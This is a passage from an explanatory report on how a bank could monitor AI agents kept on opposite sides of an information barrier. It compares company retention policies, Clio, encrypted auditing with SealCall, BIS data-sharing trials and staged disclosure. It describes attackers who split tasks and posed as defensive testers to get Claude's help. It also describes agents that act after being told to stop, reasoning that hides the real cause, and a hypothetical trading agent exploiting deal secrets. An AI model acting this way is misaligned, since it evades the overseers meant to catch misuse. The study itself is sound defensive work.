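| OpenAI: Private Retention | OpenAI's systems, encrypted | Software only, unless the law requires human review |
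| OpenAI: Safety Retention | OpenAI's systems, for flagged content | OpenAI's staff |
| Anthropic: standard terms for its strongest models | Anthropic's systems, for at least 30 days | Software by default |
| Anthropic: temporary zero retention for eligible customers | Not kept | Nobody afterwards; live filters still apply |
| Anthropic: Enterprise Frontier Safeguards | The customer's own cloud account, if it chooses | The customer |

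*From OpenAI's and Anthropic's published terms and announcements.*

Safety Retention is the main exception to OpenAI's promise of confidentiality. OpenAI can withdraw zero retention from a particular customer for particular models when reasonably necessary to investigate or prevent severe risks. Its staff may then read content that its software has flagged. But OpenAI must notify the customer in writing beforehand, so a customer that was itself misusing the model would have time to stop or go elsewhere. A bank's control room has the same problem when it wants to question a trader.

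Anthropic's *Covered Models* sets out the terms for Claude Fable 5.2 and its other strongest models. Anthropic offers the temporary zero-retention option only for eligible customers' internal business applications, with some extensions to products built on Claude, and can change or withdraw it. The filters that check each request as it arrives apply to everyone. They are roughly comparable to the monitors in the Oxford tests that read a single message.

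Thirty days is also short for detecting some kinds of misuse. A takeover can take months to negotiate, so the request that first revealed it may be deleted before the suspicious trade takes place. Detecting an advantage as faint as the German lenders' would take far more than a month's trades in one company's shares. Anthropic and OpenAI designed their retention mainly around cyberattacks and similar dangers, which can develop much faster.

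### Letting the customer handle the alerts

Under Anthropic's September announcement, *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers*, a bank can keep the conversation records in its own cloud account under its own encryption keys. Anthropic's software analyses a rolling window of these records for patterns across sessions and accounts. If it finds one, it alerts the bank, and no Anthropic employee needs to read the conversation.

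Anthropic developed the system with more than 100 customers, including large US banks. Many of these customers said that a human reviewer helps confirm real misuse and dismiss false alarms, but that the reviewer had to be one of their own employees. They must follow rules about who may see privileged legal material or nonpublic information, and they already have staff trained and cleared to see it.

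Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* concludes that the customer must now staff the alert queue. A bank with internal barriers must also decide who reviews which alerts. If an alert about the merger team's agent goes to a general computer security team, that team may learn about the deal. The bank could send each compartment's alerts to a reviewer inside that compartment, but then nobody would see a pattern spanning several compartments. Sending the alerts to the control room would avoid both problems, provided its staff know enough about computer security to understand them.

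The alerts also cover the wrong subjects for this purpose. Anthropic mentions attempts to develop cyber or biological weapons and signs of stolen login details, but not insider trading, and its software has no access to the bank's watch list. The stored records may be the most useful part of the arrangement for a control room, which could search them using its own list.

### Summaries of grouped conversations

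In December 2024, Anthropic described Clio, a system it had built to study patterns across conversations without having staff read individual chats. A language model first summarises each conversation, leaving out identifying details. Software then converts each summary into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and groups summaries whose numbers are similar. A model gives each group a title and description, again without private details. Clio discards groups that contain too few conversations or accounts, and a model then removes descriptions that still reveal too much. Analysts see only what remains, arranged from broad topics to narrower ones.

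Anthropic tested Clio on artificial conversations whose topics the company already knew, and reported that the system recovered the mix of topics with 94% accuracy. Clio also found a network of automated accounts using similar prompts to produce spam that would raise websites' search rankings. No single conversation would have revealed the network, and none broke Anthropic's rules when considered alone.

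Clio protects privacy by discarding small groups of conversations, which is also its main weakness for overseeing a partitioned firm. In the two-agent bank, the harm involves one valuation request and one purchase, so Clio would discard the group. If it kept the group, the description might give away the deal. Clio is better suited to detecting odd behaviour across many agents, such as reading the library's request list before they trade. Anthropic excluded some organisations with zero-retention agreements from the analysis, so it may have learned least about the customers with the most sensitive data.

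Later systems changed parts of this method. In February 2025 Anthropic described a monitor for models that operate a computer. It summarises each session and then summarises the summaries, which can expose a click farm, where each click on an advertisement is harmless but the total is fraudulent. Anthropic's staff could trace a suspicious summary back to the original sessions, so this version identified harm more specifically but protected privacy less.

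Clio relies on instructions and thresholds that seem to work. Urania, a system Google researchers introduced in 2025, instead adds random noise in a way that mathematically limits how much any one conversation can affect the published summaries. This guarantee, called differential privacy, would also limit how much an overseer could learn from the summaries about any single deal, for the same reason that noninterference and effective intervention conflict.

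### Misuse that no single request revealed

The companies' reports on misuse of their models give the best public examples of harm spread over many requests. In November 2025 Anthropic reported that a group it believed was sponsored by the Chinese state had used Claude to attack about 30 organisations and had succeeded against a few. The attackers divided the work into small technical tasks and told Claude that it was helping a security company with defensive tests, so someone who read only one task would have had little reason to object.

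OpenAI reported a related tactic in June 2025. A malware developer opened each account with a temporary email address, used it for one conversation to make one improvement to the code, and then abandoned it for a new one. No single account's history contained the whole program, so OpenAI could understand the project only by linking the accounts.

These wrongdoers created compartments to hide from an overseer, while a bank creates them for legitimate reasons. The effect on a monitor is similar, but a model company can remedy it more easily because it owns the records of every account and can compare them without the attackers' permission. It can also look for clues such as shared payment details or network addresses and similar wording. A bank monitor looking for a link between the merger team and the trading desk might find none of these clues, since the agents work for different people on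 different tasks.

Zero retention removes much of this evidence. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) acknowledges that its earlier safety checks for zero-retention customers assessed each interaction separately. It mentions people who repeatedly test the safeguards, coordinate across accounts or disguise threats as routine research. It also gives the example of an agent that might keep acting after someone has told it to stop. The order and the later action may be in different requests.

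### Services whose operators cannot read requests

Some services make it technically difficult for the operator to read anything. They run the model in a trusted execution environment, a part of a processor designed to hide its data even from whoever runs the machine. Apple announced such a service, Private Cloud Compute, in 2024, and Meta described one for WhatsApp in 2025.

Before sending a request, the user's device checks what software Apple's server is running. The server's processor signs a fingerprint of that software, and the device compares the fingerprint with a public list of approved versions. If the fingerprint is on the list, the device encrypts the request so that only that software can read it. Apple also left out the tools that engineers normally use to inspect a running server. Only logs and measurements that Apple has specified in advance can leave the machine.

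An overseer who later suspects misuse therefore has nothing to search. Any check must already be part of the approved software, along with a rule on what it may report. If the operator discovers a new kind of misuse, it has to publish a new version, so wrongdoers can see that something has changed. However, a bank could run a monitor in such an environment, let it read both agents' logs and allow only its verdict to leave. The next section covers designs of this kind.

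In October 2025 academic researchers showed that someone with physical access to a server could extract secret keys from several widely used types of these processors with equipment costing under $1,000. A company that owns the data centre has that access, so its customers still depend partly on its honesty and its physical security.

### Reasoning that customers cannot read

Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and this text can be valuable evidence. If the trading agent wrote that a new valuation request probably meant a takeover, the bank would hardly need to compare two logs. But several AI companies do not give customers the full reasoning.

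When OpenAI released its first reasoning model, o1, in September 2024, it showed users only a summary of the model's reasoning. Its stated reasons included wanting to monitor reasoning that nobody had trained to look acceptable, and protecting its competitive advantage, since a competitor could use the full text to train a similar model. This fear is realistic. In February 2026, Anthropic accused three Chinese AI companies of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to copy Claude's abilities, partly by having it write out its reasoning.

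The barrier in this case protects the model company's intellectual property from the bank. A summary may leave out a sentence that the bank's overseer needs, and the overseer can't check whether it has. Checking is even harder under zero retention, where OpenAI can return the reasoning to the customer in encrypted form so that the customer's agent can send it back with the next request and continue where it left off. The customer can't read the text it stores, and OpenAI, which could read it, doesn't keep a copy. After a suspicious trade, perhaps neither could examine the reasoning without the other's help.

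The full text of a model's reasoning would not settle every case. A model may give reasons that differ from what influenced it, and an agent that had learned to trade on valuation requests without identifying the cause could not state that cause in its reasoning. A bank can still make up for some of the missing information by recording what each agent read and did, since those records belong to the bank.

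### Confidentiality against safety access

Business customers argue for strict confidentiality mostly on legal grounds. A bank or law firm has promised to control who sees its clients' secrets, and another copy on a model company's servers could leak or be seen by the wrong person. Customers told Anthropic that having another company hold their data meant notifying all their own customers, updating contracts and meeting internal rules on storage and audits. OpenAI agrees that mandatory retention conflicts with many organisations' obligations.

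Anthropic replies that some misuse harms those same customers. Thieves steal companies' login details and use their accounts, which Anthropic argues is hard to detect without monitoring traffic for abnormal behaviour. It also argues that checking each interaction separately and then deleting it can't reveal an attack spread over many sessions. The experiments in the previous section support this for long tasks.

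OpenAI says software can make the comparison without giving its staff access, and Anthropic has largely accepted this for business customers. They now disagree mostly about details, such as what the model company learns from an alert. Software would have been hard to trust with this job a few years ago, but current models are good enough that the case for routine reading by a model company's staff looks weak, at least where the customer has a competent compliance team.

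The case is stronger where the customer may be the wrongdoer. An honest bank can use an alert about a rogue trader, but an alert about a company's own fraud goes to the people who planned it. OpenAI at least receives the type and severity of an alert and can decide whether to act. If the customer disputes the decision, the customer can share the conversation with OpenAI. Only an honest customer has a reason to share it, so a refusal would be some evidence of wrongdoing, though many honest law firms would also have to refuse because of legal privilege.

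When the customer is an honest bank, having the bank hold the records seems the better way to deal with harm that crosses compartments. The bank has the deal lists, trading records and staff above the wall that a model company lacks. It still has to use them, and some of the firms examined in 2012 failed to.

### What the companies' own accounts leave unknown

Almost everything known about these systems comes from the companies that sell or run them. Harvey, iManage and Intapp describe controls but do not report how often an agent crossed a wall despite them. OpenAI's August preview and Anthropic's September announcement give no detection or false alarm rates, so a bank could not use either to work out how many people to assign to the alert queue.

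The misuse reports, like court cases about insider trading, include only people who were caught. They show that linking accounts sometimes works, but not how many people divided their work more carefully and escaped notice, or how much the companies would have missed if they had kept data for less time.

Anthropic's announcement also leaves open whether its software can compare one customer's stored records with another's. If it can't, an attacker who used stolen login details to split a task among five companies' accounts might look harmless in each company's records. But such comparisons would let information from one customer's files affect how the software handles another's, and both customers' lawyers would want to know how much of that information could leak.

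## Prototypes that check across a barrier while revealing little

A control room has to know about every secret deal before it can check trades against them. Cryptography can instead let two compartments find out whether their records overlap without showing each other the records, and researchers have built prototypes based on this idea. Banks in several countries have also tried pooling limited information about suspected money launderers, which raises the same problem on a larger scale.

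### Matching two secret lists

Private set intersection finds the items that two lists share without revealing the rest of either list. Suppose a bank follows three issuers, A, B and C. The merger team has secret deals with A and B, and the trading desk has bought shares in B and C.

Each issuer has a public code: 2 for A, 3 for B and 4 for C. Each side also picks a secret key, 3 for the deal side and 5 for the trading side. All the arithmetic is modulo 23, which means keeping only the remainder after dividing by 23. The two sides then do the following:

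1. The deal side raises its codes to the power of its key. For A, 2³ = 8. For B, 3³ = 27, which leaves 4. It sends {8, 4} to the trading side.
2. The trading side does the same with its own key. For B, 3⁵ = 243, which leaves 13. For C, 4⁵ = 1,024, which leaves 12. It sends {13, 12} to the deal side.
3. Each side raises the numbers it received to the power of its own key. The trading side turns {8, 4} into {16, 12}, and the deal side turns {13, 12} into {12, 3}.

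The number 12 is in both final lists, and it stands for B. The method works because the order of the keys doesn't matter. Raising 3 to the power 3 and then 5 gives the same result as raising it to the power 5 and then 3.

If both sides send only their final lists to the control room, it learns that there is one match but not which company it is. To get the name, the control room can query the trading side's program for the number that turned into 12, which is 4, and then query the deal side's program for the company that 4 stands for, which is B. Whoever runs the trading program can tell from the first query that one of the desk's purchases matched a deal, so the desk should not run that program.

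Numbers this small offer no protection, because the trading side could try every key from 1 to 22 on the three public codes and find that only 3 and 14 produce both 8 and 4. Either key turns A into 8 and B into 4, which reveals the deals. The codes are also too simple. Because 4 is the square of 2, C's number is always the square of A's, whatever the key, so the trading side could recognize a list containing both. Real systems first scramble the names into unrelated codes and then use far larger numbers, often hundreds of digits long, so that trying every key is infeasible. Since 2019, Google has used a related method to tell people whether their passwords are among those known to be stolen, without learning the passwords.

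### Padded lists and missing entries

The mathematics protects a list only if the other side enters an honest list of its own. Suppose the trading side enters all three issuers and can see the result. Its final list is {16, 12, 3} and the deal side's is still {16, 12}, so the trading side learns that the bank has deals with A and B. A desk that followed 1,000 issuers could enter all of them and learn which ones the bank has deals with.

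The bank therefore has to authenticate the inputs. It could accept a purchase only if its order system had signed the record, so that nobody could invent one. A trading agent could still probe by buying one share in each of 1,000 companies, since those purchases would be real and the signatures valid. A minimum order size would make such a search expensive, and sending the result only to the control room would keep the agent from learning it.

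Signatures also do nothing about missing entries. If the merger team reports its deal on Wednesday, a check on Monday will find no match. Late reporting was one of the faults that examiners found in 2012. Automatic notices from the deal files would reduce this risk.

Even when both sides run the check honestly, each learns how many entries the other has, so the trading side would notice if the deal list grew from 20 companies to 21 overnight. The bank could hide this by adding dummy entries to keep the list at a fixed length.

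### Hiding an agent's work from its auditor

Checking whether lists match is simple, but an overseer may also want to judge whether an agent's next action is safe. *When Safety Checks Become Privacy Risks* (Luo, Ma and colleagues, 2026) describes SealCall, a prototype from October 2026 that lets an outside security company make part of this judgment without reading the agent's work. The paper's example is an office agent that may read internal prices but may send a customer only the public version of a quotation. To judge whether an email is safe, an auditor would normally need to see the user's instructions, the recipient and the contents, and would therefore learn the internal prices.

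SealCall puts the agent, the user and an audit service in separate domains. The agent proposes a tool call, such as sending an email. A trusted controller in the user's domain reads the proposed call, the user's task and the earlier history, and turns the relevant parts into a list of numbers. It encrypts the numbers and sends them to the audit service, which compares them with encrypted examples of unsafe calls and returns encrypted similarity scores. Only the controller can decrypt the scores, and it blocks the call if the highest one exceeds a threshold.

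Homomorphic encryption makes this possible by letting a computer do arithmetic on encrypted numbers and get an encrypted answer. The audit service never has the decryption key, but it can still detect when requests arrive and how large they are.

Luo and colleagues tested SealCall on 1,252 proposed tool calls from two public collections, of which 535 were unsafe. It scored 0.840 out of a possible 1 on F1, which combines the share of unsafe calls that a system catches with the share of its alarms that are correct. That score corresponds to catching about 445 of the unsafe calls and wrongly blocking about 80 of the 717 safe ones.

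The encryption itself did not reduce accuracy, since every encrypted decision in the test matched the unencrypted one. Scoring took an average of 0.176 seconds with encryption and about 19 millionths of a second without it. Preparing the text took longer than scoring it and brought the total to about two thirds of a second, not counting network delays. That delay would be acceptable for an agent that drafts papers for a client's board, but not for one that has to trade in milliseconds.

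Several unencrypted baselines scored higher than SealCall. Two standard classifiers, logistic regression and a support vector machine, scored 0.913 and 0.905 on the same input. StepGuard, a language model that reads the plain text, scored 0.882 on a subset of 416 calls, where SealCall scored 0.837. Encryption does not explain the whole difference, because logistic regression can also run on encrypted data. In the one configuration that the researchers timed, it took 0.043 seconds and was slightly more accurate than SealCall, while the support vector machine took more than 15 seconds. SealCall's method has the advantage that the controller can look up the past example that most resembles the blocked call.

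The benchmark may also have been too easy. With the threshold set to limit false alarms, a classifier that used only the tool's name scored 0.846, while SealCall scored 0.812. In a harder test, the researchers kept the proposed call the same and changed only what the user had authorised. They wrote 80 scenarios, each with a safe and an unsafe version, and each version worded in two ways. No method they tried on these scenarios, including SealCall, got all four cases right in any scenario.

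This is a serious weakness for a bank. An order for the target's shares looks the same whether the trading agent picked the company through ordinary research or because it noticed the merger team's request.

SealCall also does not by itself combine evidence from several compartments, because it hides the context only from the auditor. The controller has to read all of it in plain text, so a controller that combined the advisory agent's file with the trading agent's log would itself be above the wall. If each compartment had its own controller, the audit service would score each log separately and miss the same evidence as two separate monitors.

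Secure multi-party computation could join the compartments' records. Each compartment splits its records into two sets of random-looking numbers and sends one set to each of two servers. The servers work on the numbers together and combine only their final answers. Neither server can read the records alone, but the two could if they colluded, so they should belong to organisations with no reason to cooperate against the bank.

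SealCall also assumes that the audit service follows the agreed procedure. A dishonest service could return a false score that looked valid, and the controller would act on it. Luo and colleagues suggest adding a way to verify the computation.

### Simulated banks that share signs of money laundering

Criminals often move money through accounts at several banks, so that each bank sees only part of the chain. The Bank for International Settlements (BIS), an organisation owned by central banks, has run two projects to find out how much more laundering a combined view would reveal. Both used synthetic data, generated by software to resemble real payments and include laundering schemes.

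The BIS Innovation Hub's *Project Aurora* (2023) compared what an overseer could find using data from a single institution, a whole country and several countries. According to the hub's *Project Aurora Phase 2*, the data covered 29 financial institutions in six countries and more than 155,000 accounts. The project protected the data with methods including homomorphic encryption. It also tried federated learning, in which each institution trains a model on its own records and shares only what the model has learned.

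The BIS Innovation Hub's *Project Aurora* web page reports that combined analysis detected up to three times as much money laundering as the current approach and cut false alarms by up to 80%. But the current approach applies fixed rules to separate data, while Aurora applied machine learning to shared data, so the figures combine the benefit of sharing with the benefit of better software. They are also the best of several results, as "up to" implies.

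*Project Hertha*, by the BIS Innovation Hub and the Bank of England, made a fairer comparison by giving the banks and the payment system operator similar models. It used a year of simulated British payments, with 1.8 million accounts at eight artificial banks, 308 million transactions and 2,000 laundering schemes. The banks knew a lot about their own customers. The operator saw transfers between all the banks, but only the time, amount and purpose of each one and a pseudonym for each account.

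| | Banks alone | Payment system alone | Banks using the payment system's risk scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar kinds of scheme | 52% | 48% | 57% |
| New kinds of scheme | 33% | 31% | 41% |
| All schemes | 44% | 39% | 49% |

*Share of illicit accounts found; from BIS Innovation Hub.*

Sharing helped banks find about 12% more illicit accounts overall and 26% more in types of schemes the models had not seen before. It helped most with schemes that spread money over many accounts at different banks. The banks did best when they fed the operator's risk score into their own models and learned from past cases when to rely on it. Trusting the operator's score alone made detection worse.

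The gain is much smaller than in the two-agent bank, where a monitor that reads only one side may do no better than guessing. A launderer's account often looks odd even to a single bank, for example because of large cash deposits, so the banks in Hertha had useful evidence before they shared anything. A bank would probably gain more from joining its agents' logs if misuse rarely leaves signs in a single log.

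False alarms remained common. Each set-up flagged 1% of accounts, about the same share as were illicit, and even the best set-up was wrong about roughly half the accounts it flagged. The payment operator could reduce false alarms by flagging fewer accounts. Only 5% of the 500 accounts it rated riskiest were innocent, but when it flagged enough accounts to find 51% of the illicit ones, 73% of those it flagged were innocent.

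The models also needed confirmed past cases to learn from. Using a model trained on such cases, the payment operator found 39% of illicit accounts, while a model that only looked for unusual behaviour found 6%. A bank that monitors AI agents will have very few confirmed cases of one agent misusing another compartment's secret, so it may have to train its monitor on invented ones.

Hertha did not require banks to give the payment operator private data about their customers. But to keep improving, the operator needs banks to report what their investigations found, and those reports identify accounts under suspicion. The BIS Innovation Hub warns that such a system must avoid tipping off suspects, and did not address the wider legal questions in the project. In Aurora's simulation, detection was best when institutions in different countries sent protected data to one central system. This arrangement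 also has the most complex legal problems, since some countries restrict sending data abroad. As of July 2025, Aurora was in its second phase and still preparing experiments in real conditions.

### Sharing real customer information

Singapore has gone further and lets banks share real information. In April 2024, its central bank, the Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS), launched COSMIC, which it described as the first centralised platform of its kind (MAS, 2024). Six large commercial banks take part. COSMIC covers the misuse of companies and trade finance, and the financing of weapons of mass destruction.

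MHA's *Singapore has a robust framework for combatting financial crime* (2026), a government statement, says that a bank may share information about a customer only if the customer shows warning signs that meet set thresholds. Banks can query and alert each other, according to Rahmat Lim & Partners' *MAS consults on proposed digital platform for FIs to share information* (2021). A bank that suspects a company of moving money for someone else could ask another bank whether it has seen the other transfers in the chain.

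In its first year, COSMIC led banks to close more than 1,150 suspicious accounts and detect two suspicious networks, according to Sun (2026) in *S’pore tough on financial crime but some improvements needed*. These figures don't give a detection rate, because nobody knows how many launderers the banks missed or would have caught without COSMIC. They also don't show how many of the account holders were innocent. A bank that receives a warning from a competitor may find it safer to close an account than to investigate it, and the customer may then have trouble opening one elsewhere.

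Singapore had to change its law before the banks could share this information. Rahmat Lim & Partners' *Bill passed to establish platform for financial institutions to share information* explains that banks may use COSMIC only to detect or prevent financial crime, and that sharing would be voluntary at first and later compulsory in some higher-risk cases. In May 2026, the Financial Action Task Force, which sets international standards against money laundering, recommended that Singapore expand the platform. The expansion will take two years and keep safeguards against closing accounts too readily, according to Singapore Polytechnic's *Singapore Expands Financial Crime Information-Sharing Network* (2026).

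MAS is also working on data sharing that is not triggered by a suspicion. In May 2026 it announced a trial that combines data from five banks to train models that detect scams (MAS's *Monetary Authority Of Singapore Collaborates With Banking Industry To Harness Artificial Intelligence* (2026)). It plans to begin a study in early 2027 for an industry-wide system (Zaidi's *Singapore working towards industry-wide AI system to detect scams across banks* (2026)).

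The United States removed a legal obstacle to information sharing but did not build a platform for it. Under the safe harbour in Section 314(b) of the USA PATRIOT Act of 2001, customers cannot successfully sue financial institutions for sharing information about suspected money laundering or terrorist financing if the institutions follow the rules. An institution must notify FinCEN, the US Treasury's financial crime unit, that it intends to share, and check that the other institution has done the same. It must keep the information secure and use it only for limited purposes, such as reporting a suspicion or deciding whether to keep an account open. It still may not reveal that it has filed a suspicious activity report with the government.

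Sharing under section 314(b) is voluntary and uses real customer information, often to answer a question about one customer or transaction. It does not produce a common set of records, like Hertha's, that would let someone calculate a detection gain or a false alarm rate. The safe harbour covers only suspected money laundering and terrorist financing, so two banks could not rely on it to search each other's AI agent logs for other kinds of misconduct.

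Inside one bank, the control room is already allowed to see both sides of a barrier, so the bank doesn't need encryption to make the check lawful. Encryption can still reduce how many deals the control room's staff learn about. The case for it is stronger between organisations, for instance when agents from two companies share a task and neither company is allowed to read the other's records.

### Disclosure in stages

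COSMIC's thresholds are a form of staged disclosure, in which an overseer starts with very little information and gets more only with a reason. A bank could do the same with its agents' logs. A program would first report that a purchase matched a secret deal. A control room officer could then see the company's name and the time of the trade, and later ask for the records of what the trading agent had read. The officer would open the agents' full logs only if those records suggested misuse, and would question the trading desk last.

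Each step needs a rule for when the officer may take it. An officer who decides alone may take a step out of curiosity, so the bank could require a second person's approval and record the reason. If the rule is too strict, officers may stop too soon, as compliance staff at Wells Fargo Advisors did in the Burger King case.

### Five arrangements compared

An overseer can use match-only checks, encrypted computation or staged disclosure instead of reading everything. The overseer can also receive only aggregate statistics, such as how often the desk's purchases matched secret deals over a year. Anthropic's Clio takes this approach to conversations.

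| Arrangement | What the overseer learns | Harms it misses | Whom the bank must trust | How it can leak |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trusted overseer above the wall | Everything in both compartments' records | Misuse of secrets nobody recorded; evidence the overseer overlooks | The overseer, and anyone who can read its notes | Careless talk, stolen notes, blocked trades |
| Match-only checks | Whether two lists overlap, and perhaps where | Trades in related securities; entries missing from a list | Whoever supplies the lists | Padded lists, repeated checks |
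| Aggregate statistics | Totals and rates over many trades | A single misuse, or a few | Whoever collects the records behind the totals | Comparison of one total with the next |
| Disclosure in stages | An alert, then more detail about some cases | Anything that does not trigger the first alert | Whoever approves each step | Questions to staff; alerts so frequent that most files get opened |
| Encrypted computation | The answer to a question set in advance | Harms the question does not cover | The programmers, the holders of the keys, and whoever supplies the data | The answer itself; the timing and size of requests |

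In the two-agent bank, a trusted overseer that read both logs could connect the valuation request, the trading agent's visit to the library and the share purchase. It could do so by Monday evening, three days before the announcement, even if nobody had thought of the library as a risk. But it would also learn about every other deal at the bank, including those nobody had misused.

A match-only check would report that the desk had bought shares in a company with a secret deal. It would not show whether the agent had read the library's request list, so the control room could not tell misuse from luck. If an honest desk made 1,000 purchases a year, choosing at random among the companies it follows, and 2% of those companies had secret deals, it would produce about 20 matches a year. The check would also miss the trade if the agent had bought options on the target and the bank's list contained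 only shares, or if the agent had bought a competitor's shares, hoping they would rise too.

Aggregate statistics would hide Monday's purchase among the others but might expose repeated misuse. If the trading agent used the merger team's secrets for one purchase in 50, the number of matches in a year would rise from about 20 to about 40, and chance alone would rarely cause such a large increase. After one month, the expected number would be between one and two for an honest agent and between three and four for a dishonest one, which are too close to tell apart. Updating the total every day would undermine the protection. If the total rose on a day when the desk had bought only one company, anyone who knew the trades could identify the deal. The bank could publish totals less often or add random noise to them, but either would make misuse harder to detect.

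With disclosure in stages, Monday's match would be one of about 20 the officer examined that year. The access records would show that the trading agent had opened the request list a few hours after the merger team's request, which would justify opening both full logs. In most of the innocent cases, the officer could stop after learning the name of one company. The officer would have to finish by Thursday to prevent the fund from profiting, and a long backlog like Wells Fargo's would make the review too late.

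The bank could program a single encrypted computation to look for a request by the merger team, a later visit to the request list by the trading agent, and a purchase of the same company's securities soon afterwards. The control room would receive an alert about Monday's trade but learn nothing about purchases that happened to match a deal without such a visit. A trusted execution environment could run the same program faster, but the bank would then rely on the security of the processor.

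This works only if someone at the bank had already realised that the request list could reveal a deal. If the trading agent had noticed that the merger team was booking flights to the target's home city, the program would find nothing, though a person reading both logs might spot the connection. The bank could add flight bookings to the program afterwards, but it could rerun the program on Monday's records only if it had kept them.

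None of the five arrangements prevents a blocked trade from giving the deal away.
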